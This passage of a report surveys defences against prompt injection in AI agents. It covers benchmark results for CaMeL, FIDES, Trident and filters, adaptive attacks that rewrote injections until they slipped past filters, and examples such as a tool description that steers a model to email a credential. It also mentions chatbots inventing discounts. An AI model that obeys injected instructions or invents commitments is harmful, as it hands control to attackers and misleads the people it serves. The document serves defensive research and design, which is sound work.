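
Many tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for an assistant in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The benchmark hides attackers' instructions in what the assistant reads. *Trident* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo using the same models. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1 and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *AgentSys* (2026) also found no successful attacks against CaMeL, and measured a lower completion rate of about 30%.

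AgentDojo is fairly easy for designs that fix the plan in advance, because only 20 of its tasks require the assistant to choose actions based on what it reads. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. In one, the user asks the assistant to handle whatever a caterer's email requests and to pay from the team's account.

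The table gives results for GPT-4.1 first, then Claude Sonnet 4.5. Trident is also the name of the researchers' system. In the last column, every request for approval was granted during the test.

| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% / 86.6% | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% |
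| CaMeL | 42.3% / 46.4% | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0% / 0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 25.8% / 38.1% | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% / 84.5% | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% |
| Trident | 68.0% / 79.4% | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% |

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call because the call depended on untrusted data, even though it contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information the plan needed.

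FIDES did far better when it could ask the user to approve actions that its policy would otherwise block. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed more of the attacked tasks than any other system in the table. But in 90% of those runs, its planning model had read text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's review was the only safeguard. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Judging by the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, real users are unlikely to be so careful.

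*INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" control on agents that run shell commands and found that it barely changed the rate of successful attacks. The control checked commands against a policy based on the user's request, but it left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the agent's main model presumably still read the attacker's text. The result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, but it suggests that developers who copy only one part of the design can't count on its full guarantee.

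### Letting a measured amount through

Trident is meant to recover some of the lost usefulness by letting untrusted text influence the plan a little. It has a privileged planning model and a quarantined data model, and adds a third model that writes the rules for the task. This policy model receives only the user's request, the tool descriptions and a fixed policy from the administrator.

Ordinary code checks everything the three models produce. As in the design by Jacob and colleagues, the planning model can ask about untrusted text and receive answers from a fixed list. Trident also counts how much these answers reveal. Each one uses up as many bits of a budget, β, as it can carry, so a yes or no uses one. Events that an attacker can cause, such as a failed query or a blocked call, count against a second budget, σ. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can then choose among at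 most

2^(β + σ)

different courses of action that an outsider could observe. The researchers proved this and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

The number of possible courses of action can still be very large. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow about 17 million courses of action (2²⁴), compared with the 960 outputs of version A, and nobody could review them all. In their main tests, the researchers set the budgets high enough that no run used them up. They credit the results to the policy, the user's review and hiding the text.

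The administrator's policy is probably the more useful guarantee, because it limits what any of those courses of action can include. In the catering example, it allows payments of at most $5,000, and only to three suppliers already on file. The user can't approve anything outside the policy. An attacker might still get the wrong supplier paid, but could not get money sent to a new account.

Trident also withstood attacks designed to beat it. The strongest succeeded 10.0% of the time when the test granted every request, and every success involved a request that showed the attacker's action.

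Whether this security makes an assistant more useful depends on how often people attack the assistant. With GPT-4.1, the undefended agent completed about 86% of ReplanInject tasks without attacks and 20.2% under attack, while Trident completed 60.7% and 54.2%. Trident would therefore complete more tasks overall only if attackers tampered with more than about 43% of them. Few assistants are attacked that often, so the reason to accept Trident's lower completion rate without attacks is the damage a successful attack could do.

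### The bill for extra models

These designs also cost more to run, because they use several models instead of one. Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 per ReplanInject run, depending on the model, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for the undefended agent. A Trident run took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. CaMeL was cheaper, costing about three times as much as no defence on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1.

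The cost depends heavily on the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested assistants that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. On 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, CaMeL cost $5.40 and FIDES cost $76.07. FIDES processed almost 52 million input tokens, compared with 3 million for CaMeL. Extra checks against misleading on-screen images raised CaMeL's cost to between $11.57 and $18.37.

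A simple component costs less to run, because one short call replaces a whole conversation. For a task that fits a short form, the more secure design is also the cheaper one. Security costs extra when an agent has to do open-ended work and the developer also wants a guarantee.

### Defences that rely on the model

An operator who can't accept these losses can leave the agent unrestricted and rely on the model, or a filter in front of it, to resist attacks. This often works well against familiar attacks but much less well against new ones.

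In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five special tokens that a developer can place before the input to make a model ignore instructions in its data. With the tokens in place, hand-written attacks on the largest of their benchmarks succeeded only 0.24% of the time, averaged over four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Attacks in which software uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective text still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2% without the tokens.

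An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested such attacks on published defences. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the study assumed an attacker with access to the model's weights, a lot of computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Under those conditions, attacks on many of the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. The study is hard to repeat because people often helped to write the attacks. It is also a worst case, since few criminals have the weights of a commercial model.

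Ma and colleagues tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who knows only whether each attempt succeeded. A second model examined the results and rewrote the attack over six rounds, which got it past several filters that had looked strong. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard had blocked all of the benchmark's standard attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%.

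Filters can reduce usefulness too. PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, cut the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed text it needed. An operator who chooses a filter to avoid the loss of usefulness from CaMeL may therefore still lose much of that usefulness, without getting CaMeL's security guarantee.

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, but it also lost the most usefulness on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't get it past CaMeL when CaMeL's policies are right, because the policies depend on where a value came from. Progent, which limits an agent's tools with rules that a model writes, seemed a good compromise on these tasks, losing at most 7 percentage points of usefulness. But Progent updates its rules after reading tool results, which an attacker can influence. On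 another set of tasks, ReplanInject, where the test approved every update, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent.

Attacks also succeeded more often when users gave vaguer instructions. With no defence and GPT-4o-mini, the standard attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the agent had to take its instructions from the content it read, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list". The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more precise requests. The groups contain different tasks, so vagueness may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that a narrow job is safer than an open one, even with the same agent and tools.

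### What developers report about their newest models

Frontier developers train their models to resist prompt injection and publish the results in system cards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from August 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find them.

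OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. That looks like an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the tests may have changed between the two reports.

Anthropic's reports are consistent with this. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by an outside security company, Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so even the October figures may no longer describe its best model.

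Training seems to protect a model much better against direct attacks from users in a chat than against indirect attacks hidden in the documents it reads. A component that processes strangers' emails is therefore exposed to the kind of attack the model resists less well, even though nobody chats with it.

A 2.9% success rate also becomes a greater risk if an attacker can keep trying, whereas repeated attempts don't weaken a limit in ordinary code. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The 95% figure isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI's tests use attacks chosen to be effective. TechRepublic notes that test percentages like the 2.9% are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

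### Are better models closing the gap?

There is evidence that better models could close the security gap by resisting attacks on their own, which would make bounded designs less necessary. There is also evidence that they could work better within the restrictions, so bounded designs would sacrifice less performance.

Some models now resist the attacks in older benchmarks so well that researchers learn little from the tests. *Trident* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence, and the model resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks. The researchers avoided the latest frontier models because developers train them to resist this kind of attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. With no defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

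But these scores don't show that the models can recognise every attack. On ReplanInject, where some injections are written as if the email's author had continued the message, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's score of zero as evidence of general immunity. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model tested.

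Stronger models also seem to lose less performance under restrictions. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data in the messages between agents lowered those two models' completion rates by less than one further point. The earlier attack on a team of CaMeL agents had shown that this separation was necessary.

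These losses are much smaller than the 40 points in *Trident*, but stronger models explain only part of the difference. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so no policy could block a legitimate action. In the ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, policies blocked harmless calls almost half the time. An operator who needs the policies should expect a larger loss than the AssetOpsBench figures suggest, even with a strong model.

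Some of the loss looks recoverable. *Trident* examined 48 failed runs. In 27 of them, the planning model picked the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the data model gave a wrong answer or the planner stopped early. Only one run failed because it needed text that the design kept hidden. A better model could avoid most of these mistakes without any change to the limits.

But even a better planner can't overcome every restriction, because under CaMeL it still has to write its program before any model reads the email. If the user says "do what Jane's email says", the request doesn't help distinguish Jane's instructions from an attacker's, and no policy can always separate them. On tasks like this, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded even against Trident when the test granted every approval. A more capable model might notice a request that didn't sound like Jane, but a clever attacker would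 write one that did sound like her.

### Are bounded designs easier to analyse?

The case for bounded designs is that they are easier to analyse, suffer fewer successful attacks, and cause less harm in total. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

The best-supported claim is that a bounded component is easier to analyze than an open-ended chat. A developer can review all of version A's possible outputs in advance. Jacob and colleagues' guarantee holds whatever model a developer uses, because it depends on which values can pass between the two models. For an open-ended chat, a developer can report how many attacks failed in testing but can't list everything the model might write.

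An analysis of one component doesn't automatically apply to the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that when agents individually protected by CaMeL work together, the protection of the plan fails if one of their tools returns untrusted data and the agents can freely use each other's results in new requests. In their tests, few attacks succeeded this way (0.5% with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro). All the successful attacks passed from one agent to another as trusted instructions, and separating the channels stopped them.

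### Do they suffer fewer successful attacks?

There is good evidence that strict designs prevent strangers from taking over an agent's actions. *Trident* and *AgentSys* both report no successful attacks against CaMeL, and bias in its favor is unlikely because each paper promotes its own system. Adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues support the same conclusion. The evidence for each newer design is weaker because it comes mainly from the people who built it.

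These benchmarks count an attack as successful only if it achieves a particular goal, such as sending money to the attacker. They would miss an attack that moves a résumé up four places in a ranking, or a false review that changes a purchase. A bounded component can therefore have an attack success rate of zero and still be easy to mislead. The evidence also doesn't cover some systems that look bounded, such as the exploitable GitHub jobs in which the model had no tools but a script used its output without checking it.

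For chat, the claim depends on which attacks count. Version A is immune by design to attacks that aim for an insult or a history essay. Both versions are open to attacks that aim for an undeserved refund. Tests on agents suggest that version A would resist these better, but the agents faced hostile documents rather than dishonest users. If version B had the same checks in code as version A, the difference in undeserved refunds could be small.

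### Do they cause less harm in total?

The claim about total harm has the weakest support. A bounded design can limit the damage from one successful attack, but total harm also depends on how many systems people deploy, how often strangers reach them and how long errors go unnoticed. Suppose 3% of attacks on a chat system succeed and only 0.3% of attacks on a component do, but the component receives 20 times as many. The component would then have twice as many successful attacks. Each might do less damage, but an operator would have to measure the damage to know.

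Incident reports can't settle which approach is easier to secure, because chat users can see and publicise failures that would go unnoticed in an embedded component. An applicant who loses an interview to someone whose résumé contained hidden text that manipulated the screening model sees only a rejection. Public reports therefore probably undercount the harm from embedded components, especially from small errors that affect many people.

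Dramatic cases are also more likely to become public for other reasons. The Cline incident became public in detail because a researcher had found the flaw and written about it, and Meta had to notify state authorities about the stolen Instagram accounts. Researchers who earn bounties have a reason to look for agents that can leak data or run code rather than components that misfile letters. The two incidents show how much damage an unguarded action can do, but not how often this happens.

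The reports also don't include the total number of uses, so they can't establish a failure rate. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so it would produce many more reported failures than a bank's letter sorter even if each conversation were safer than each letter. A useful comparison would need the number of tasks each design handled, the number of attempted attacks and the resulting losses, including unreported ones.

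The losses should include the work that a restricted system fails to do. In the experiment by Jacob and colleagues, protection stopped an attack that worked on almost every bug report, but it also left 42 more bugs unrepaired. If the reports come from the public and the agent can publish code, the protection is probably worthwhile. If a team's own employees write all the reports, it could do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

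## When is open-ended chat worth its risks?

Restrictions can also prevent useful work that chat would have done. A shop that replaces version B with version A stops helping customers whose problem doesn't fit one of version A's six intents. The best argument for open-ended chat is that it can help those customers.

### Requests that no designer listed

Designers can list only the requests they foresee. If a customer's parcel contains someone else's order, version A may not list a reason that fits, but a chat assistant can read the description, ask a question and suggest what to do. The customer can also correct it if it misunderstands. In the bug-fixing experiment described earlier, the agent solved about a third fewer problems when it received a form instead of the user's own words.

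In 2023, when many companies felt pressure to release a chatbot, McCallum argued that "you don't win by saying 'no' to everything". McCallum expected rewards such as better products and more efficient customer service.

The benefit of chat depends on how many requests fall outside the list. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, version A handles 95% of them, and an employee spends £4 worth of time on each of the rest. Chat could then save at most 500 × £4 = £2,000 a month on refunds, before the cost of running and monitoring it. One invented discount of £6,000 would cancel three months of savings. A tutoring service has no realistic equivalent of version A, because almost every question a student asks would fall outside any list.

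The ability to ask clarifying questions is a weaker reason to choose open-ended chat, because version A can ask them too, with prepared text and buttons. The model needs to write its own sentences only if the service has to explain, compare or advise.

### A person reads each answer

In a chat without tools, an answer has no effect until someone reads it. A user who gets a nonsensical reply can ignore it or ask again, but when a model that sorts letters makes a mistake, the letter goes to the wrong queue before anyone notices.

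This safeguard works best when readers know the subject. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that even AI agents built for outside customers typically assist experts, who do the final check. But members of the public often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Jake Moffatt, for example, had no obvious reason to doubt the airline chatbot's reply.

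Readers may also check a chat assistant's answers less as it improves. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially if it has been reliable.

The argument that readers can act as a safeguard fails for some vulnerable users, because they may welcome the replies that harm them. Someone with an eating disorder may welcome advice to eat less, and someone with paranoid beliefs may welcome a reply that confirms them.

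### Little for an attacker to take

A chatbot with no tools, and no private data in its training or input, gives an attacker little to steal or misuse. Latio's *LLM Security Architecture*, an undated article by a security practitioner, says that a company chatbot of this kind has "zero security concern".

According to the article, this assessment would change if an operator added private data to the input, let a program run the model's output as commands, or added a cache that reuses one user's answer for another. If someone got the model to write a malicious script, the cache could pass it to the next person who asked a similar question.

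Latio is largely right about stolen data and hijacked actions, but the article treats misleading answers mainly as a matter of user awareness. User awareness doesn't help a shop that has to honour an invented promise, or a child who gets harmful advice. Users also share private data, such as medical results or contracts. Hidden instructions in a pasted document can leak this data to an attacker only if the chat has a way to send it out, such as loading images from other websites.

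The argument no longer holds once the operator adds tools, though the chat window may look the same. OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack, but it can handle customer enquiries and debug code. According to IMDA, OpenClaw's developers launched it with limited security controls. The agency advises against using it unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or payments.

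David C recommends assuming that a prompt injection is, at worst, as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Each new tool therefore needs its own security review. A team that adds order lookups in March and refunds in June has built version B, perhaps without deciding to.

Chat is easiest to justify when requests are too varied to list, users can judge the answers, and the model has little to leak or misuse. An assistant that helps a company's engineers compare designs could meet all three conditions. Operators can also limit who uses a chat instead of what people may ask. McCallum gives the example of a service for licensed medical practitioners who prove their identity, and expects fewer attacks from them because they use it for work. A public companion chatbot for teenagers is much harder to justify, even if it has no tools, because many of its users can't be expected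 to judge its answers.

### What organisations actually build

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with steps that developers set in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

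In the survey, 68% of the systems ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. These figures measure only how long a model works alone, so they don't show that organisations avoid open-ended chat. Version B would probably count as running fewer than five steps even though its users can type anything, because a chat assistant returns control to the user after every reply.

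The interviews are better evidence that many deployed agents aren't mainly chat services. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. The other five, including voice agents, had to respond in real time.

The teams chose fixed workflows mainly for control and reliable results, with experts able to check the work. They said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they got indirectly from limits such as read-only access. In the survey, 69% of the systems retrieved confidential data. The popularity of fixed workflows therefore suggests that they are easier to make reliable, but it is weak evidence that they resist attacks better.

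These percentages may not apply to agents in general. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, and the study relies on what they said about their own systems. Pan and colleagues caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Models have also improved since 2025, so some teams may have loosened their limits.

### Moves between free-form and fixed designs

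There is less evidence about organisations that switch from one design to the other. Pan and colleagues found that research prototypes ran more steps without human involvement than deployed systems did. They interpret this as a sign that developers experiment with autonomy and then reduce it for release. But they compared different systems, so the finding doesn't show that any particular team made its agent less autonomous.

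IMDA describes a move towards a freer design at Dayos, a company that sells AI automation. Dayos replaced its conventional system for internal IT requests with an agent that reads every request and decides how to handle it. The company sorted requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
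|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and adjust it until the user agrees; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between programs | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The company is describing its own product and gives no error rate or comparison with the old system. Its account is useful as an example of a design but doesn't show how well the design works.

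Dayos also seems optimistic in classifying password resets as low in severity and fully reversible. The Meta incident shows that they can be neither. A second reset can return an account to its owner, but it can't undo the harm if an intruder has already read private messages. Dayos handles requests from known employees, which reduces the risk, but the right level of control still depends on both the action and who can request it.

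Two larger companies in IMDA's guidance describe tighter limits. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract information from a customer's financial documents and draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. They can't start work on their own, and employees make the decisions. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents built into outside software to that software, so they can't act across the company's other systems. These accounts also come from the companies themselves and include no measured results. IMDA says most agents in businesses combine fixed rules with some autonomy, which is consistent with the interviews by Pan and colleagues.

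### The duty to say that it is AI

Under the EU's AI Act, some duties depend on whether people interact with a system, and others depend on its purpose. Chat services more often face the duties tied to interaction, but a component that nobody talks to can still face duties because of its purpose.

Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have had to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI. This applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. The European Commission (2026) explains in guidelines published in July that the purpose is to help people decide how far to trust the output and avoid relying on it too much. Even a single prompt and reply can count as an interaction.

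The guidelines cover customer-service chatbots, AI companions and agents that deal with people while carrying out a task. An agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. The rule doesn't apply to spam filters and back-end tools that people can't interact with. It therefore covers Version B of the shop, but probably not a bank's letter sorter.

Version A is harder to classify. The customer writes free text and receives a decision based on it, but ordinary code makes that decision and the model only fills in three fields. Adding a chat window would probably bring it under the rule. A cautious shop could disclose the AI either way, since this takes only one sentence.

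The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls this exception limited. If the general public can use a system, the provider must also consider children, older people and people with disabilities, even if the system isn't aimed at them. Notices that children may see must be easy for them to understand.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine does little to reduce the main risks of chat, because they may still follow its bad advice. The operator may also remain liable for false statements, as in the Munich case about Google's summaries.

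Some rules go further to protect vulnerable users. According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, the EU has since February 2025 banned harmful uses of AI that exploit people's vulnerabilities. California's Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user, at least every three hours during a long conversation, that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service, so it would not cover version B.

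### Duties that depend on purpose

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs for recruitment, so a system can be high-risk even if nobody chats with it. These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

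Technical standards weren't ready, which was one reason for the delay. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to that month's update of the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Once the duties apply, organisations that use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people will have to tell those people about it. A job applicant would then know that a model had helped to assess them, which would make a rejection easier to question. The disclosure wouldn't reveal whether another applicant had manipulated the ranking.

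A general-purpose chat assistant may also count as high-risk because of how its provider describes it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for many purposes and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. A provider that advertises a chat assistant for "any task", and gives recruitment as an example, could therefore face the duties that apply to recruitment software.

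Classification is easier for a component built for one task, because its provider can usually tell from the start whether the task is high-risk. But under the draft, companies couldn't avoid the duties by adding a human reviewer or dividing up the work. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't change the classification. Enzai, an AI governance company, quotes a passage under which linked AI systems count as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a hiring decision split among five small components would still fall under the rules.

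The Act also affects businesses that adapt someone else's chat system. An employer that changes the system's intended purpose to ranking applicants can take on the provider's obligations if the change makes the system high-risk.

| Rule or guidance | What it depends on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities | The system's effect on people | In force |
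| EU duty to disclose AI | Direct interaction with people | In force |
| California's companion chatbot law | A chatbot that can serve as a companion | In force |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as CV sorting | The system's intended purpose | Apply from December 2027 |
| EU guidelines on high-risk classification | How the provider presents the system | Published as a draft in May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | An organisation's use of AI agents | Voluntary |
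| UK advice on prompt injection | What the model reads and can do | Advice |

### What official security guidance recommends

Official security guidance mostly concerns what a model can do, whether or not people chat with it. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. David C also advises operators to log the model's tool calls and investigate failed ones, because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

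The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends human approval before a model sends email outside the organisation, changes permissions or runs scripts. IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model, such as blocking access to a tool instead of telling the model not to use it. If an organisation has to rely on weaker limits, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review. It also says fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do.

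Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Strict limits also reduce what agents can do. The Record reports that one safeguard David C mentions would, as even its author acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

An operator can follow all of this guidance and still offer open-ended chat. The shop could keep version B's conversation but remove the assistant's power to issue refunds. When a customer wanted a refund, the assistant could open version A's form, and the code behind it would approve or reject the request.

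## How does a team choose a design and check that its limits hold?

A team can decide how open a system should be by starting from the harm it could do and working back to the text that could cause that harm. One procedure has five steps:

1. List every consequential action the system can take.
2. Mark every source of untrusted text.
3. Remove each path from that text to an action, or narrow the path if the task depends on it.
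4. Choose the least open design that still does the task.
5. Write down what the system must never do, and which code prevents it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, tells security teams to trace how low-trust text could lead to a consequential effect, then identify the independent control that limits it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several design patterns, because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

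### From actions back to untrusted text

The shop's system can pay refunds and show order details. Version B can also write statements that the shop may have to honour. In a larger system, software can help find such actions. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes a program that searched the code of 65 agent projects and listed 23,866 operations that might affect security, or about 367 per project. People still have to decide which ones matter. Such a search would probably miss the invented discount, because code that sends a reply to a customer looks harmless.

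OpenAI suggests comparing systems by their "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome a system can produce before another independent decision is needed. For the shop, this is the largest refund that can go out without an employee's approval. For Cline's issue sorter, it was running a stranger's code.

The customer's message is untrusted text and, less obviously, so are product names written by outside sellers and delivery notes written by a courier. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, treats everything a tool returns as untrusted, including error messages.

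A tool's description can also be a source of risk. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email tool whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. A harmless description tells the model to fill in a fixed template, while a malicious one tells it to copy a credential into the email. A reviewer who read only the code could not tell the harmless tool from the malicious one.

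Programmers can trace a value through ordinary code line by line, but *Sightline* (2026) points out that no code describes what happens inside a model call. The safe assumption is that every input affects every output. This catches every path from input to output, but it also flags many that don't matter. In version A, the assumption has little downside. The customer's message goes into the call, so the team treats all three fields as if the customer had chosen them.

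A team can usually break a path in more than one place. Meta describes three options for an email assistant: it can read messages only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The shop can't completely break the path from message to refund because customers have to explain what went wrong, but version A narrows it to three fields.

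### The least open design that works

The strictest design isn't always the right one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if the file assistant described earlier could use only prepared commands, it would lose most of the benefit of using a model.

The shop should first consider a web form with menus and no model. If customers can reliably pick their own order and reason, a model only adds cost and mistakes. The team could run several hundred past requests through the form, then version A, then a chat with prepared replies, and then version B. It should stop at the first design that resolves enough of them, after counting the cost of employees who handle the rest.

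For version A, the list of things that must never happen might be:

- The system refunds an order from another customer's account.
- It pays more than the customer paid, or more than £50 without an employee's approval.
- It sends a customer wording that nobody has approved.
- It changes any record other than the refund and its log.

Ordinary code can enforce every line. "It must never be fooled" would be useless on this list because no code can check it.

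Spending limits alone would miss some actions. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The limits may permit both the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

### Checking all 960 outputs

Before launch, the team can set a policy for each of version A's 48 combinations of intent and reason. For each, it asks what an honest customer needs and what a dishonest one could gain. Four of the rows might look like this:

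| Intent and reason | If the customer is honest | If the customer is lying | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, arrived damaged | They deserve the money | They keep a good product and get the money | Pay up to £50 once the parcel has arrived; an employee checks larger claims |
| Refund, never delivered | They deserve the money | They get a free product | Pay only if the delivery record agrees |
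| Exchange, arrived damaged | They need a replacement | They get a second product | Send it when the first one comes back |
| Cannot tell | They need help | They waste an employee's time | Pass the request to an employee |

The model may also misread an honest customer. Showing the customer the three fields before acting on them would catch many of these mistakes.

A short program can then feed all 960 outputs to the refund code, using test accounts, and confirm that nothing on the "never" list happens. The model takes no part in this test, so the result doesn't depend on how well anyone can write an attack. The program should also try outputs that the schema forbids, such as another customer's order number, in case the format check fails. The test accounts need to include orders that differ in price, age and delivery status.

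The team can test version B's refund tool in the same way, but not its replies.

### The most the shop can lose

The caps on refunds give the shop a limit on its losses. With the illustrative caps used earlier, 1,000 hostile accounts can take at most

1,000 × 2 × £50 = £100,000 a month.

Nothing about the model appears in this calculation. Even an attacker who controlled every word of its output could get no more in refunds.

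The number of accounts is the weak point, because the shop can't know how many hostile customers will sign up. With 10,000 accounts, the limit would be £1 million. Adding the £1,000 daily cap would lower it to £31,000 in a 31-day month, however many accounts there were. But on days when thieves used up the cap, honest customers would have to wait for their money.

Actual losses should be much lower, since each account needs a real order that passes the other checks. If the shop can't afford the worst case, it can lower the caps or send more refund requests to employees. The calculation assumes the code counts correctly, and it covers only refunds, not version B's invented discounts.

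### What a clean test result means

The shop also needs to know how often the model picks the wrong field, and only testing can answer that. Suppose the team runs 3,000 independent trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. A shop with 10,000 requests a month could still have ten failures a month at that rate.

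Results from small tests are much less certain. Li and colleagues built PACE, which checks each tool call just before it runs. In their small adaptive test, attackers reached none of 30 forbidden targets. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, even for attacks of the same kind.

The rule also assumes that the test would detect a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises readers who see a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the shop's test checks only for undeserved payments, it will miss every honest customer the system wrongly refuses. Repeating 30 requests 100 times each covers only 30 situations, so the results don't count as 3,000 independent trials.

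### Attackers choose their own inputs

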